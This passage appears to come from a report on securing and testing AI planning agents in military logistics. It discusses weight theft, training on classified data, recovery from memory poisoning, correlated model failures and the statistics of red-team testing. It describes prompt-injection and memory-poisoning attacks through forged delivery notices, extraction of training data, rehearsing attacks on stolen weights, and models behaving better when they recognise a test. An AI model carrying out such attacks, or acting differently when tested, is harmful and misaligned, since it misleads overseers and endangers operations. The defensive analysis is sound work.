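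This works only if the software checks the clerk's permissions rather than the agent's. Developers often give an agent a single account with broad access because it has to serve many people. The agent might then read the operations plan and tell the clerk that the fuel is being held for an offensive on Friday. Instructing the model not to disclose secrets would not reliably prevent this, since it might fail to follow the instruction. The headquarters also has to protect stored conversations and draft orders, because a draft based on a secret plan can be as sensitive as the plan.

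Access rules also depend on correct labels. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot programme to use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind the programme, outdated procedures had caused "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. Faster and more consistent labelling would help retrieval. But if an AI tool marked a secret plan as unclassified, the retrieval software would follow its rules correctly and still give the plan to the clerk. An enemy could also try to plant text that makes the tool choose a lower label.

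Even correct labels do not prevent every leak. Records of a fuel delivery, a road closure and cancelled leave might each be unclassified but together reveal the date of an attack. A human analyst can make the same connection, but an agent can search thousands of records in the time the analyst takes to read one. The headquarters would have to limit which collections the agent may combine, as well as which documents each user may open.

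### Training a model on secrets

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Department of War was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go to an accredited data centre for training. The department would keep ownership of the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials intended to begin with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the resulting models performed.

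Training could teach a model the vocabulary, formats and patterns of military intelligence better than a few retrieved passages can. But training puts the information into the weights, so the model can use it without retrieval software first checking the user's permissions. No part of the weights corresponds neatly to one surveillance report, so an administrator cannot hide that report from one user and show it to another. If officials later withdrew the report, they could delete it from a document store at once, but the only sure way to remove its influence from the model would be to retrain the model without it.

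Models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and other researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to output passages it had memorised. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 of queries. Developers can block a particular attack like this one, but they have no general way to show that no other attack will extract the same text.

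The cautious rule is therefore to treat a trained model as being as secret as the most secret material in its training data, and to admit only users with clearance for all the data. This would suit a small team of analysts who share the same access, but in a logistics headquarters a few highly classified reports would shut out most of the planners. Engineers could instead train a small set of additional weights on each category of secret material and load only the sets for categories that a user is cleared to see. Keeping the categories separate would then depend on the software that loads the weights.

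Secure data centres help protect the material from outsiders during training, but they do not determine what the finished model will tell an authorised user. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of companies now sells tools to help government agencies use language models without exposing information to the wrong people, and that one founder put the market at about $2 billion. For a supply headquarters, retrieval limited by the user's own permissions seems the better choice wherever it performs well enough, and training on secrets should need a separate justification.

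### What an enemy could do with stolen weights

A model's weights are valuable to an enemy even if they contain no secrets. An attacker who uses a commercial model through its developer's servers pays for each attempt, leaves records and may lose the account. With a copy of the weights, the attacker can test attacks in private for as long as computers are available, and can calculate how each change to a hostile text would alter the model's output, which is much more efficient than trial and error.

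A stolen copy of the model weakens any assurance based on a low attack success rate. Suppose only one hostile report in 100,000 would redirect the planning agent. An enemy testing ten reports a second on the stolen copy could try 864,000 in a day and expect to find eight or nine that work. The enemy would then send only those, so the headquarters would never see the failed attempts that might have warned its staff of an attack.

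An enemy who stole the weights could rehearse attacks on them, but would still need to imitate the agent's other software and the format of its reports, and limits enforced outside the model would still apply. The enemy could also rehearse without the stolen weights, because attacks developed on one model often work on another. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack slower and less certain to succeed. Secrecy doesn't protect an agent built on an open-weight model, since the enemy can download the same file. Testers of such an agent should have full use of the weights when they attack it.

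Forces may also carry models closer to the enemy. At Ivy Mass, Ellis's armoured vehicle held computers that could run applications locally when connections failed. If a vehicle like that carried a large model, an enemy that captured it could obtain the weights. Encryption would help if the crew or the hardware could destroy the key in time.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published at RAND in 2024 by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the usual starting point for discussing how to protect model weights. It lists 38 ways to attack them, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

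| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years and $1 billion |

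Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, preparing for disloyal staff and hiring outside teams to try to steal them. They expected the highest level of security to require years of further research and help from governments. A model used to plan military operations would be an obvious target for attackers at levels 4 and 5.

The weights are only as safe as the least protected copy. The department might store its copy on an isolated classified network while the developer keeps another on computers that thousands of employees use for research. A hostile intelligence service would target the developer's copy. That copy would lack any later training on classified data, but it could still be similar enough to the military version for the service to rehearse attacks on it.

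Developers have since adopted some of these ideas. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its February 2025 safety framework to recommend stronger security for more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter controls with Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop attackers weaker than the most capable states.

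Limiting the rate at which data can leave the network makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days, giving the defenders far longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and it does little to protect a short secret document.

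The contractor framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 would probably require more security for the most capable AI than the developers' 2025 measures. But its effect depends on whether officials apply it to developers' own copies of the AI or only to the copies that developers supply.

### Security at the developers

Two incidents in October 2026 involved companies whose models the department had used or was using. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations.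 It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its flaw-reporting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer later pleaded not guilty.

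Neither incident is evidence that anyone stole a model. But both companies' reassurances rest on their own investigations, and finding no signs of theft is convincing only if their monitoring would have detected one. The Anthropic intrusion could also put the weights at risk indirectly, because internal messages can reveal who administers important systems and how those people write, which would help an attacker impersonate a colleague. Separating business systems from the servers that hold weights reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because some employees use both.

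The intrusion probably had little direct effect on American classified networks. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers lets the department replace one that suffers a serious breach, but it also gives an enemy more companies to attack, and the department has to examine the security of each.

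### What supplier certificates attest

A certificate can spare the department from repeating some of that examination. Mondaq describes the American scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as a unified way to assess contractors that handle certain regulated data. At its middle level, assessors or the contractor itself check 110 requirements, such as stronger logins, encryption and plans for responding to an intrusion. The scheme protects sensitive but unclassified information on the contractor's systems, and separate rules cover classified work. The department suspended the scheme's second phase in July 2026.

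Britain's equivalent, Defence Cyber Certification, covers a supplier's whole organisation and has four levels, from 0 to 3. Companies confirm their compliance every year and fully recertify every three years, according to Defence Digital's *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026). The scheme also requires Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed certificate, for systems critical to the business. The Ministry of Defence has asked all its industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026.

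These certificates are useful evidence for the platform claim because a company that controls its accounts and patches its software is less likely to lose the planning agent's weights or let an intruder alter an update. The evidence is weaker when a company assesses itself. The law firm Freshfields notes that in 2025 the US Department of Justice settled with several companies that had accepted cyber-security terms without investing enough to understand and meet them.

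A company's certification does not cover how its model behaves. An assessor can confirm that only a few engineers are allowed to alter the weights and never test the model against planted instructions or check it for a backdoor. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must add Congress's AI security framework to CMMC, after which assessments could also cover poisoning and theft of weights. The department would still have to test the planning agent itself, because a supplier's certificate could remain valid even if the supplier replaced the agent's model with one that obeyed every planted instruction.

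## Keeping the mission going after a successful attack

Cyberworthiness includes the claim that the mission can continue after a successful attack, because a commander who needs ammunition at the forward depot by Thursday still needs it if someone has compromised the planning agent.

Suppose attackers succeed against one headquarters once a year and stop its planning for two weeks. They succeed against another four times a year, but its staff recover within six hours each time. The second headquarters is easier to break into, yet it loses one day of planning a year instead of fourteen.

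The US Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February, requires testers to measure how well a system can prevent, detect, contain, mitigate and recover from the loss of critical functions "in required mission timelines". They must do this before every decision to authorise a system. The manual's entry on AI lists poisoning, altered analytics and model extraction but gives no method for recovering a compromised agent.

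### One compromise from start to finish

Suppose the planning agent keeps notes between sessions. At 07:00 on Monday it reads a forged delivery notice telling convoys to avoid a bridge until noon. The agent saves the rule but not the time limit, so every later plan avoids the bridge. The headquarters issues supply orders at 06:00 and 18:00.

| Stage | What a tester records | Result in this example |
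|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time from the first corruption to detection | 27 hours, with two sets of orders affected |
| Isolating | Time from detection until the agent can do no more harm | 40 minutes |
| Carrying on | Share of orders that staff issue correctly and on time without the agent | 18 of 24, or 75 percent |
| Restoring | Time from isolation to a clean, working agent | 35 hours and 20 minutes |
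| Relying on it again | Time until staff use its drafts as before | Three more days, while planners check every draft |

### Noticing that something is wrong

Staff usually notice a crashed server within minutes, but a redirected agent is harder to spot because it keeps producing tidy orders, only some of which are wrong. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that an agent with malicious instructions in its memory can still appear useful on normal tasks. In the example, a clerk discovers the false rule only because a driver mentions having crossed the bridge.

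Monitoring the agent's files is of limited help in detecting attacks. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on 55 attacks in which a compromised agent altered its own memory, instructions or settings, and on 60 sessions of ordinary work. One detector caught all 55 attacks but raised an alarm in 58 of the ordinary sessions. Another raised three false alarms but could assess only 23 of the attacks, of which it caught 15. The system's records correctly showed which file had changed and which program had changed it, but this did not separate attacks from normal work, because the agent makes both kinds of change from the same account.

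Even three false alarms in 60 sessions would mean about five a day for a headquarters that runs 100 sessions daily. If every alarm shut the agent down, the detector would cause more outages than most attackers, and an enemy could trigger it on purpose. Checking the drafts against the route database, which lists the bridge as open, seems more promising. Staff could also give the agent a practice order with a known answer before each deadline, but this would expose the false rule only if the correct route crossed that bridge.

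Testers know when the corruption began because they planted it, whereas in a real attack nobody may ever find out. The Department of War's manual also lets testers use a "white card", which means skipping part of an attack, such as the break-in, to concentrate on what follows. A team could write a false rule into the agent's memory and time the staff's response, without first spending weeks developing an injection that works.

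### Isolating the agent

Administrators isolate the agent by disabling its accounts and its connections to the databases. They should copy its memory and logs before restarting anything, since a restart may erase evidence. They also have to trace everything the agent has written since Monday morning. The false route may already be in a transport schedule, another agent's notes or a briefing that an officer typed from a draft. On a network without logs, like the early NGC2 prototype, they would largely be guessing.

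The time it takes to isolate an agent often depends more on who has the authority to do it than on the technology. If only a colonel may switch the agent off, and the colonel is asleep, 40 minutes can become four hours. A headquarters with a good fallback can give that authority to the duty officer, because a mistaken shutdown then does little harm.

### Working in a degraded state

Engineers often design civilian machinery to stop when conditions go beyond what they have tested. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, argues that a military system should often continue in a degraded state instead, because inaction can be a mission failure. It recommends that designers specify in advance how an AI system should behave when it loses contact with its operator or its confidence drops. This fallback behaviour should be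 cautious by default and hand control back to the operator as soon as contact or confidence is restored.

The planning agent may draft the southern route without any sign of doubt, so its confidence is a poor signal of whether to fall back. A person or separate software has to make that decision. The headquarters could also prepare intermediate modes. In one, the agent starts with an empty memory and reads the three databases but no contractors' reports. In another, a planner works out every route and the agent only fills in the order form. Each mode would need its own tests. Sofia and colleagues rate their proposed methods as largely proven in civilian settings but not yet under hostile conditions, so their paper supports the design principle more than any particular fallback.

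The meaning of a 75 percent figure also depends on which orders were late. If the six late orders were for office supplies, the mission has barely suffered, but if they were for artillery ammunition, it may have failed. Testers should therefore report which orders were late or wrong, as well as how many.

### Restoring a known good state

Restarting the agent reloads the model but does not necessarily clear its memory. If the attack saved a false rule to a file, the agent will read it again in the next session.

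*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 such cases through 24 combinations of model, memory system and agent software. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2 percent of cases, and in 50.3 percent it caused the intended harm in a later task. The researchers then asked each poisoned agent to clean up its memory, without telling it which record was bad. The agents removed or neutralised the bad record in 86.3 percent of poisoned cases, but they also kept all the required good records in only 56.1 percent, so an agent that forgets the false bridge closure might also forget a real weight limit.

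The results depended heavily on the combination of model, memory system and agent program. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the clean-up fully succeeded in 93 percent of poisoned cases under one agent program and 24 percent under another. A headquarters therefore cannot use the name of the model or the memory product to predict how well its agent will recover. An investigator who has found the bad record can delete it directly, which should work better than a general request to clean up.

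Deleting the original record may still leave traces. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research into what remains in an agent's active summaries, plans and cached working state after deletion. Poisoned memory can also strengthen with use. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent saves a malicious action as a successful experience and then treats it as a precedent. After two sets of orders that use the southern road, the agent's notes might list it as a reliable route without mentioning the bridge.

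Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's whole memory avoids the need to find every trace of the attack. Chen, Denis and colleagues found that backups the agent could not access restored the original files after all eight attacks they tried. When the agent's own account could access the backups, an attack destroyed them too. The researchers did not solve how to choose which backup to trust. A backup is clean if it was made before the attack began, but investigators may not be sure when that was. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but restoring it discards more legitimate work.

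A restored agent also has no record of what happened after the backup. Working from Sunday's memory, it might draft a second order for the forty pallets that left on Tuesday. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that a restored agent can repeat an irreversible action or revive a withdrawn permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offered any way to roll an agent back. The headquarters could prevent duplicate orders by keeping a register of issued orders outside the agent and having software check each new draft against it.

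For supply planning, the simplest remedy may be to give the agent no lasting memory. It would reread the databases before each set of orders, and the staff would lose little beyond the agent's notes on their preferences. Administrators would still have to check the databases, but they already have to do that.

### Relying on the agent again

Once the agent is clean, the headquarters must choose between the version that testers assessed, which the enemy has just defeated, and a corrected version that may resist the attack but has not been tested. Sofia and colleagues hold that every update, retraining run or reconfiguration needs fresh evidence that the system is still safe, secure and effective. The Department of War's manual likewise requires testers to verify that a fix works and does not introduce a new weakness.

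Full retesting could take weeks. Meanwhile, the headquarters could run the old version with fewer permissions, for example with contractors' reports blocked. Testers would replay the original attack and variations on it against the corrected version, then repeat the ordinary planning tests, since a model retrained to distrust road closures might ignore a real one. Planners could also work out each order themselves before looking at the agent's draft. Three days of this would cover six sets of orders, enough to catch a gross fault but not a rare one. If the headquarters replaces the vendor's model, it also needs a new authorisation.

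### One model behind many units

When one headquarters loses its planning agent, a neighbouring one can usually take on some of the work. It may not be able to if both use the same model, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If three headquarters each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing their agents on a given day, all three will lose them together about once in 8,000 days, but if the same weakness accounts for the whole risk at all three, this will happen about once in 20 days.

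Different units could use different models, since the Department of War already has several AI suppliers for its classified networks, but models from different suppliers could still fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made similar mistakes on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together.

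*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that such findings depend on the baseline, since two unrelated models may fail together because some questions are hard. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because switching models won't help with a problem that is hard for all of them. Whatever the cause, though, a headquarters that needs a backup won't have one if it fails at the same time as the main model.

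Shared mistakes are also only indirect evidence about whether attacks transfer between models, and the direct evidence is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. But the attacks in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* often transferred between models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, between 50.5 and 62.6 percent of attacks transferred from one open model to another.

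A second model provides much less protection than expected if some attacks work on both models. Suppose 5 percent of an enemy's attacks redirect the first model and 5 percent redirect the second. If the two were independent, 0.25 percent would redirect both. If half the attacks that work on the first also work on the second, 2.5 percent would redirect both, ten times as many. That is still half the 5 percent risk of losing both agents to the same attack when they run the same model, so a second model may be worth having.

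### Choosing different models, and what it costs

A force could measure how differently two models behave before it pairs them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with ordinary file compression. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

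distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. Tieman and Markou adjusted this distance for the mix of characters in each text and compared 38 models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the most different, a drop of 48 percent. When they compared the answers by meaning instead, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. They tested plain models on exam questions, so the measure can help shortlist pairs but is not yet evidence about agents under attack.

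Using several different models has drawbacks. Three models, each in four configurations, make twelve systems to test, and Sofia and colleagues warn that some combinations in a mixed fleet may lack valid test evidence. Every extra supplier also needs a security inspection. Resistance to planted instructions varies widely among models, and a force that adds a weak one for variety gives the enemy an easier target.

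Using a second model to check the first has similar limits. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The backups that differ most from the model are ordinary software, such as a route calculator that cannot read a delivery notice, and people who can plan without a model.

### What staff must still be able to do by hand

To issue an order without the agent, planners must know how much stock each depot holds, convert unit returns into quantities, choose vehicles and a route, and decide who goes short when there is not enough. In case the network is also down, they should have blank order forms, fuel-use tables, a list of telephone numbers and a recent copy of the stock records.

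The number of planners matters as much as their skill. Suppose an order takes two hours to write by hand and eight are due every twelve hours. One planner per twelve-hour shift can finish six, the 75 percent in the earlier example, while two could finish all eight. If the headquarters has cut a planning post because the agent does most of the drafting, training the remaining planner will not fully make up for the loss.

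Skills fade without practice, and evidence from other professions suggests that judgement may fade faster than routine skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. They could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If supply planners are similar, they may remember how to fill in the form but be slower to see which unit will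 run out first.

### Removing the AI in the middle of a task

An account from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a useful baseline, a brigade staff that used AI tools throughout its planning during a rotation at a US Army combat training centre. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, much faster than most brigades manage there. It also kept to the Army's rule that a headquarters may use only one-third of the available time and must leave the rest to its subordinate units. According to the account, the speed was valuable mainly because it gave the commander and staff more time to understand the problem and decide which risks to accept.

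These results show how fast a staff can plan with AI, but not how well it copes when the AI fails. An exercise controller could test this by switching the tools off without warning at hour 12. The staff can resume quickly if they know what the tools had finished and what assumptions the tools had made. Otherwise, they may have to start again. The controller would record how long the staff take to resume work, when they finish the order and how many errors it contains, then compare these results with those of a staff that planned by hand from the start. Repeating the exercise after six months of daily AI use would show whether the gap between the two staffs is growing. In a harder version, the tools would stay on but give subtly false answers, so the staff would also have to notice the problem.

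Existing rules allow for such an exercise. The Department of War's manual lists continuity of operations among its types of test and calls for representative operators, maintainers and defenders to take part where practicable. The result would also limit when the staff could rely on the AI. If they took 40 hours to finish the order after losing it, they could keep to the one-third rule only for operations with at least 120 hours' notice.

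## How testing produces evidence and how much it can prove

Switching off a headquarters' AI during an exercise produces evidence about recovery. Evidence for most of the other claims comes from attacking the system with permission and recording what happens. American military testers do this in a settled order. CSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information centre, described a six-phase process like the one Joiner recommended to Australia. The second phase maps the ways into the system, and the last two are a cooperative assessment and an adversarial one. OPTEVFOR (2025), the US Navy's operational test force, kept both assessments in its October 2025 handbook.

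### Mapping the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in, cause an effect or take data out. Under the Department of War's manual on cyber testing, a working group looks for these points in the system's communications, software, hardware, supply chain and human users, and diagrams them. For conventional software, these are mostly connections and accounts. For the planning agent, the group would also have to list every source of text the model reads, including contractors' delivery notices, the comments field in the stock database and the agent's own saved notes. A source belongs on the diagram if an outsider can write to it, even if the text passes through many other systems before it reaches the model.

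The manual's entry on AI does not name prompt injection, so a group that relied on it might miss the delivery notices.

The group then ranks the possible attacks by the harm they would do to the mission. In one common method, people playing the attackers and defenders work through each attack around a table with the system's operators and designers. Someone playing an attacker might propose faking a report that a bridge is closed, and a logistics officer could say whether a day's delay would matter. This produces a prioritized list of attack scenarios with recommended tests for each. The manual warns that the list should inform later testing without limiting it, since the people at the table can rank only the attacks they have thought of.

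### The cooperative search

In the cooperative stage, the operators give the testers accounts, network diagrams and settings. According to DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, this stage should thoroughly describe the system's security in its real operating context, and it can replace the reconnaissance an attacker would otherwise have to do. A hostile intelligence service might study a headquarters for two years. A red team with only three weeks can instead start from what the cooperative testers found.

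Testing mainly produces a list of weaknesses, with the severity of each and the steps to reproduce it. Testers may look for existing intrusions and backdoors before they start, so that they do not mistake a compromised system for a normal one.

Cooperative testers of the planning agent would get the model's standing instructions, its list of tools and the settings of any filter. They could plant an instruction in each source of text and trace whether it reached the model, changed a database query or altered the draft order. This would show which safeguard stopped each attack. Suppose the model ignores 280 of 300 hostile notices and the permission rules block the requests that result from the other 20. A tester who looked only at the final orders would record 300 clean results and not know that relaxing one rule could let through as many as 20 attacks.

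### The adversarial test

In the adversarial stage, the red team tries to defeat the mission, for example by keeping ammunition from reaching the forward depot by Thursday. It can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. The team might steal a contractor's password, use it to send a notice that diverts the convoy, and then flood headquarters with urgent requests so the approving officer has less time to check each draft.

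DOT&E (2018) called for these tests to include representative users, administrators and network defenders, as well as the help desk and user training. This is especially important for an agent whose drafts need human approval. If an engineer who knows about the test approves the drafts, the result is poor evidence of what a tired supply officer would do at 05:30.

The test produces evidence about the mission, including what the attackers achieved, whether the staff noticed and how well they recovered. The Department of War's manual requires the report to give the configuration the team tested, how it differed from the plan, the techniques they used and any steps they skipped. Testers may not leave out a component because they expect it to fail, since that would let a programme get a clean report by excluding its weakest part.

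For general AI, the report must also record the model version, standing instructions, tools, memory and randomness settings, because all of these can affect the result. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same hostile notice may fail nine times and work on the tenth. A red team therefore has to repeat each attack, whereas an exploit against conventional software usually works reliably or not at all. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set separate procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

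Testing needs skilled people. *Capability Assurance Mechanism*, a report by an Australian parliamentary subcommittee, found that demand for testing in Australian defence projects exceeded Defence's capacity. Many projects relied on contractors, and sometimes on the equipment's manufacturer. A manufacturer knows its product well but has an interest in the result, and the same is true of an AI developer that tests its own model. The report also found that Defence's cyber worthiness processes were still under development, while those for air, land and sea were mature.

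### What a clean record proves

USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing, acknowledges that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components". Testers have to work from a sample, which limits what they can prove statistically.

Let p be the chance that a single attack succeeds. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. For a claim with 95 percent confidence, testers find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

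(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the source of the earlier figure of 1 percent for 300 attacks without a success. After 30, testers can say only that the rate is below about 10 percent.

A perfect record against 300 attacks is still limited evidence, because an agent can get one by luck. If twenty headquarters each ran this test on an agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent, about one of them would see no failures.

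If one attack in 300 succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent. The testers can fix the weakness and try again, but the 299 failed attacks may not count as evidence about the corrected version. A team that keeps making fixes and rerunning the same 300 attacks will probably get a clean record eventually, but that record will show only that the agent resists those 300 attacks, which is a much weaker result than the formula suggests.

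### How small rates add up

Suppose an enemy gets 200 hostile documents into the agent's reports, and each has a 1 percent chance of redirecting it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

or about 87 percent. The chance passes one-half at the 69th document. An agent whose tests support a rate of "below 1 percent" could therefore still be more likely than not to fail during a determined campaign.

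To keep the total risk from 200 hostile documents below 5 percent, the headquarters would need each one to have less than about a 1 in 3,900 chance of succeeding. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 11,700 test attacks without a success. The calculation is the same if fifty headquarters use the same agent and each receives four hostile notices, because the enemy has still made 200 attempts.

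This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Sending the same notice two hundred times is closer to making a single attempt, although the model's randomness gives each copy some chance of succeeding where the others fail. A competent enemy would therefore vary the wording.

### Related attacks and new ones

Testers often write a few attacks and reword them many times. Suppose 300 attempts consist of ten attacks, each worded thirty ways. If all wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has made only ten independent attempts. If none succeeds, the team can conclude only that the success rate is below about 26 percent.

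Usually the versions are only partly related. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials in such a sample as

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of versions of each idea and r is the correlation between their results. With thirty versions and a modest correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts are worth about 44, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

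An agent's memory can also make trials dependent on each other, because a note saved during the twelfth attack may affect the thirteenth. Clearing the memory before each trial restores independence but tests only a newly installed agent. A better method is to copy the memory of an agent that has been in service for a month and restore that copy before every trial. The result then applies only to that memory, so testers would need to repeat the trials with several other memories.

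Larger samples do not help if the enemy uses a method that the testers never tried. If the testers draw their attacks from twenty known techniques and the enemy has another that works half the time, the headquarters learns nothing about it from a clean record, whether over 300 attempts or 300,000. The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force found that defences designed for known attacks were not effective against novel ones. It also judged researchers' benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. Nasr and colleagues later found that defences that had looked almost perfect failed against adapted attacks, which supports both of the committee's findings.

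A test report should therefore describe the attackers' effort as well as their success rate. For example, it might record that six experienced testers with full access to the system worked for eight weeks and found their last successful attack in the third week. This is less precise than a percentage, but it gives a better idea of how much effort a hostile state would need to succeed.

The testers also need to keep some attacks secret. If the developer trains the model on them before the test, the score will no longer predict how the agent handles new attacks. An enemy who obtains the test material could look for attacks it does not cover. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in service, so even realistic attacks can produce results that are too favourable.

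### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The arithmetic treats the system as a fixed object with a single success rate. Richard and colleagues examined how far such assumptions hold for agents used in military command and control. They reviewed 240 practices, including metrics, protocols and required procedures, from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions in four groups.

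| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent builds its own sequences of actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different effects |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The system's connections are fixed before use | The agent may gain tools, databases or helper agents later |
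| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step depends on the last, so small early differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole as it did alone | One agent's free text becomes another's input |
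| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent is opaque, changes over time and may act too fast |

Their example of the first problem is an agent that reallocates units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as "unit reassignment", test one and assume the other was equally safe.

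In another example, an agent keeps a record of ships' positions across changes of watch. It passes its own inferences to the next officer along with the sensor reports, without marking which is which. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, although they did not exist when testers assessed it. Since nobody has changed the software, normal procedures do not require a new test.

In one experiment, an attacker combined two models to produce unsafe outputs. Each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone, but the combination succeeded 43 percent of the time. Testers therefore cannot certify a group of agents by testing each one separately. The attacker chose how to combine the models, so the 43 percent figure does not predict how often a headquarters' own agents would fail. Testing the whole group is also hard. In seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating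 agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a tester could easily miss a real fault.

Richard and colleagues conclude that most assurance cases for agents are weakest in the argument linking the test data to the claim. Even when the claim is clear and the data are accurate, the tested agent may differ too much from the one in service for the data to support the claim.

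### Ten narrower claims

They then identified ten claims that testers would have to establish to repair the argument, all narrower than "the agent is safe to use". The table below summarises each claim, the kind of evidence that might support it, and the main obstacle.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a limited role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of conditions | War is harder to describe in advance than roads or weather |
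| Testers can spot an unsafe path behind a good answer | Checks on each tool call and its order | Labelling is costly, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Software checks dangerous actions first | Formal rules applied to each request | Mission goals are vaguer than rules |
| Testers can tell real change from random variation | Repeated runs that set a baseline | Good averages can hide unstable cases |
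| Investigators can find what caused a change | Logs, replays and deliberate edits to memory | A replay covers only what the logs captured |
| Corrections spread through the agent's memory in time | Records of which conclusions rest on which facts | Harm can occur before every copy is corrected |
| Confidence in single agents carries over to the group | Retests of the group in different arrangements | No unified public method exists for attacking whole groups |
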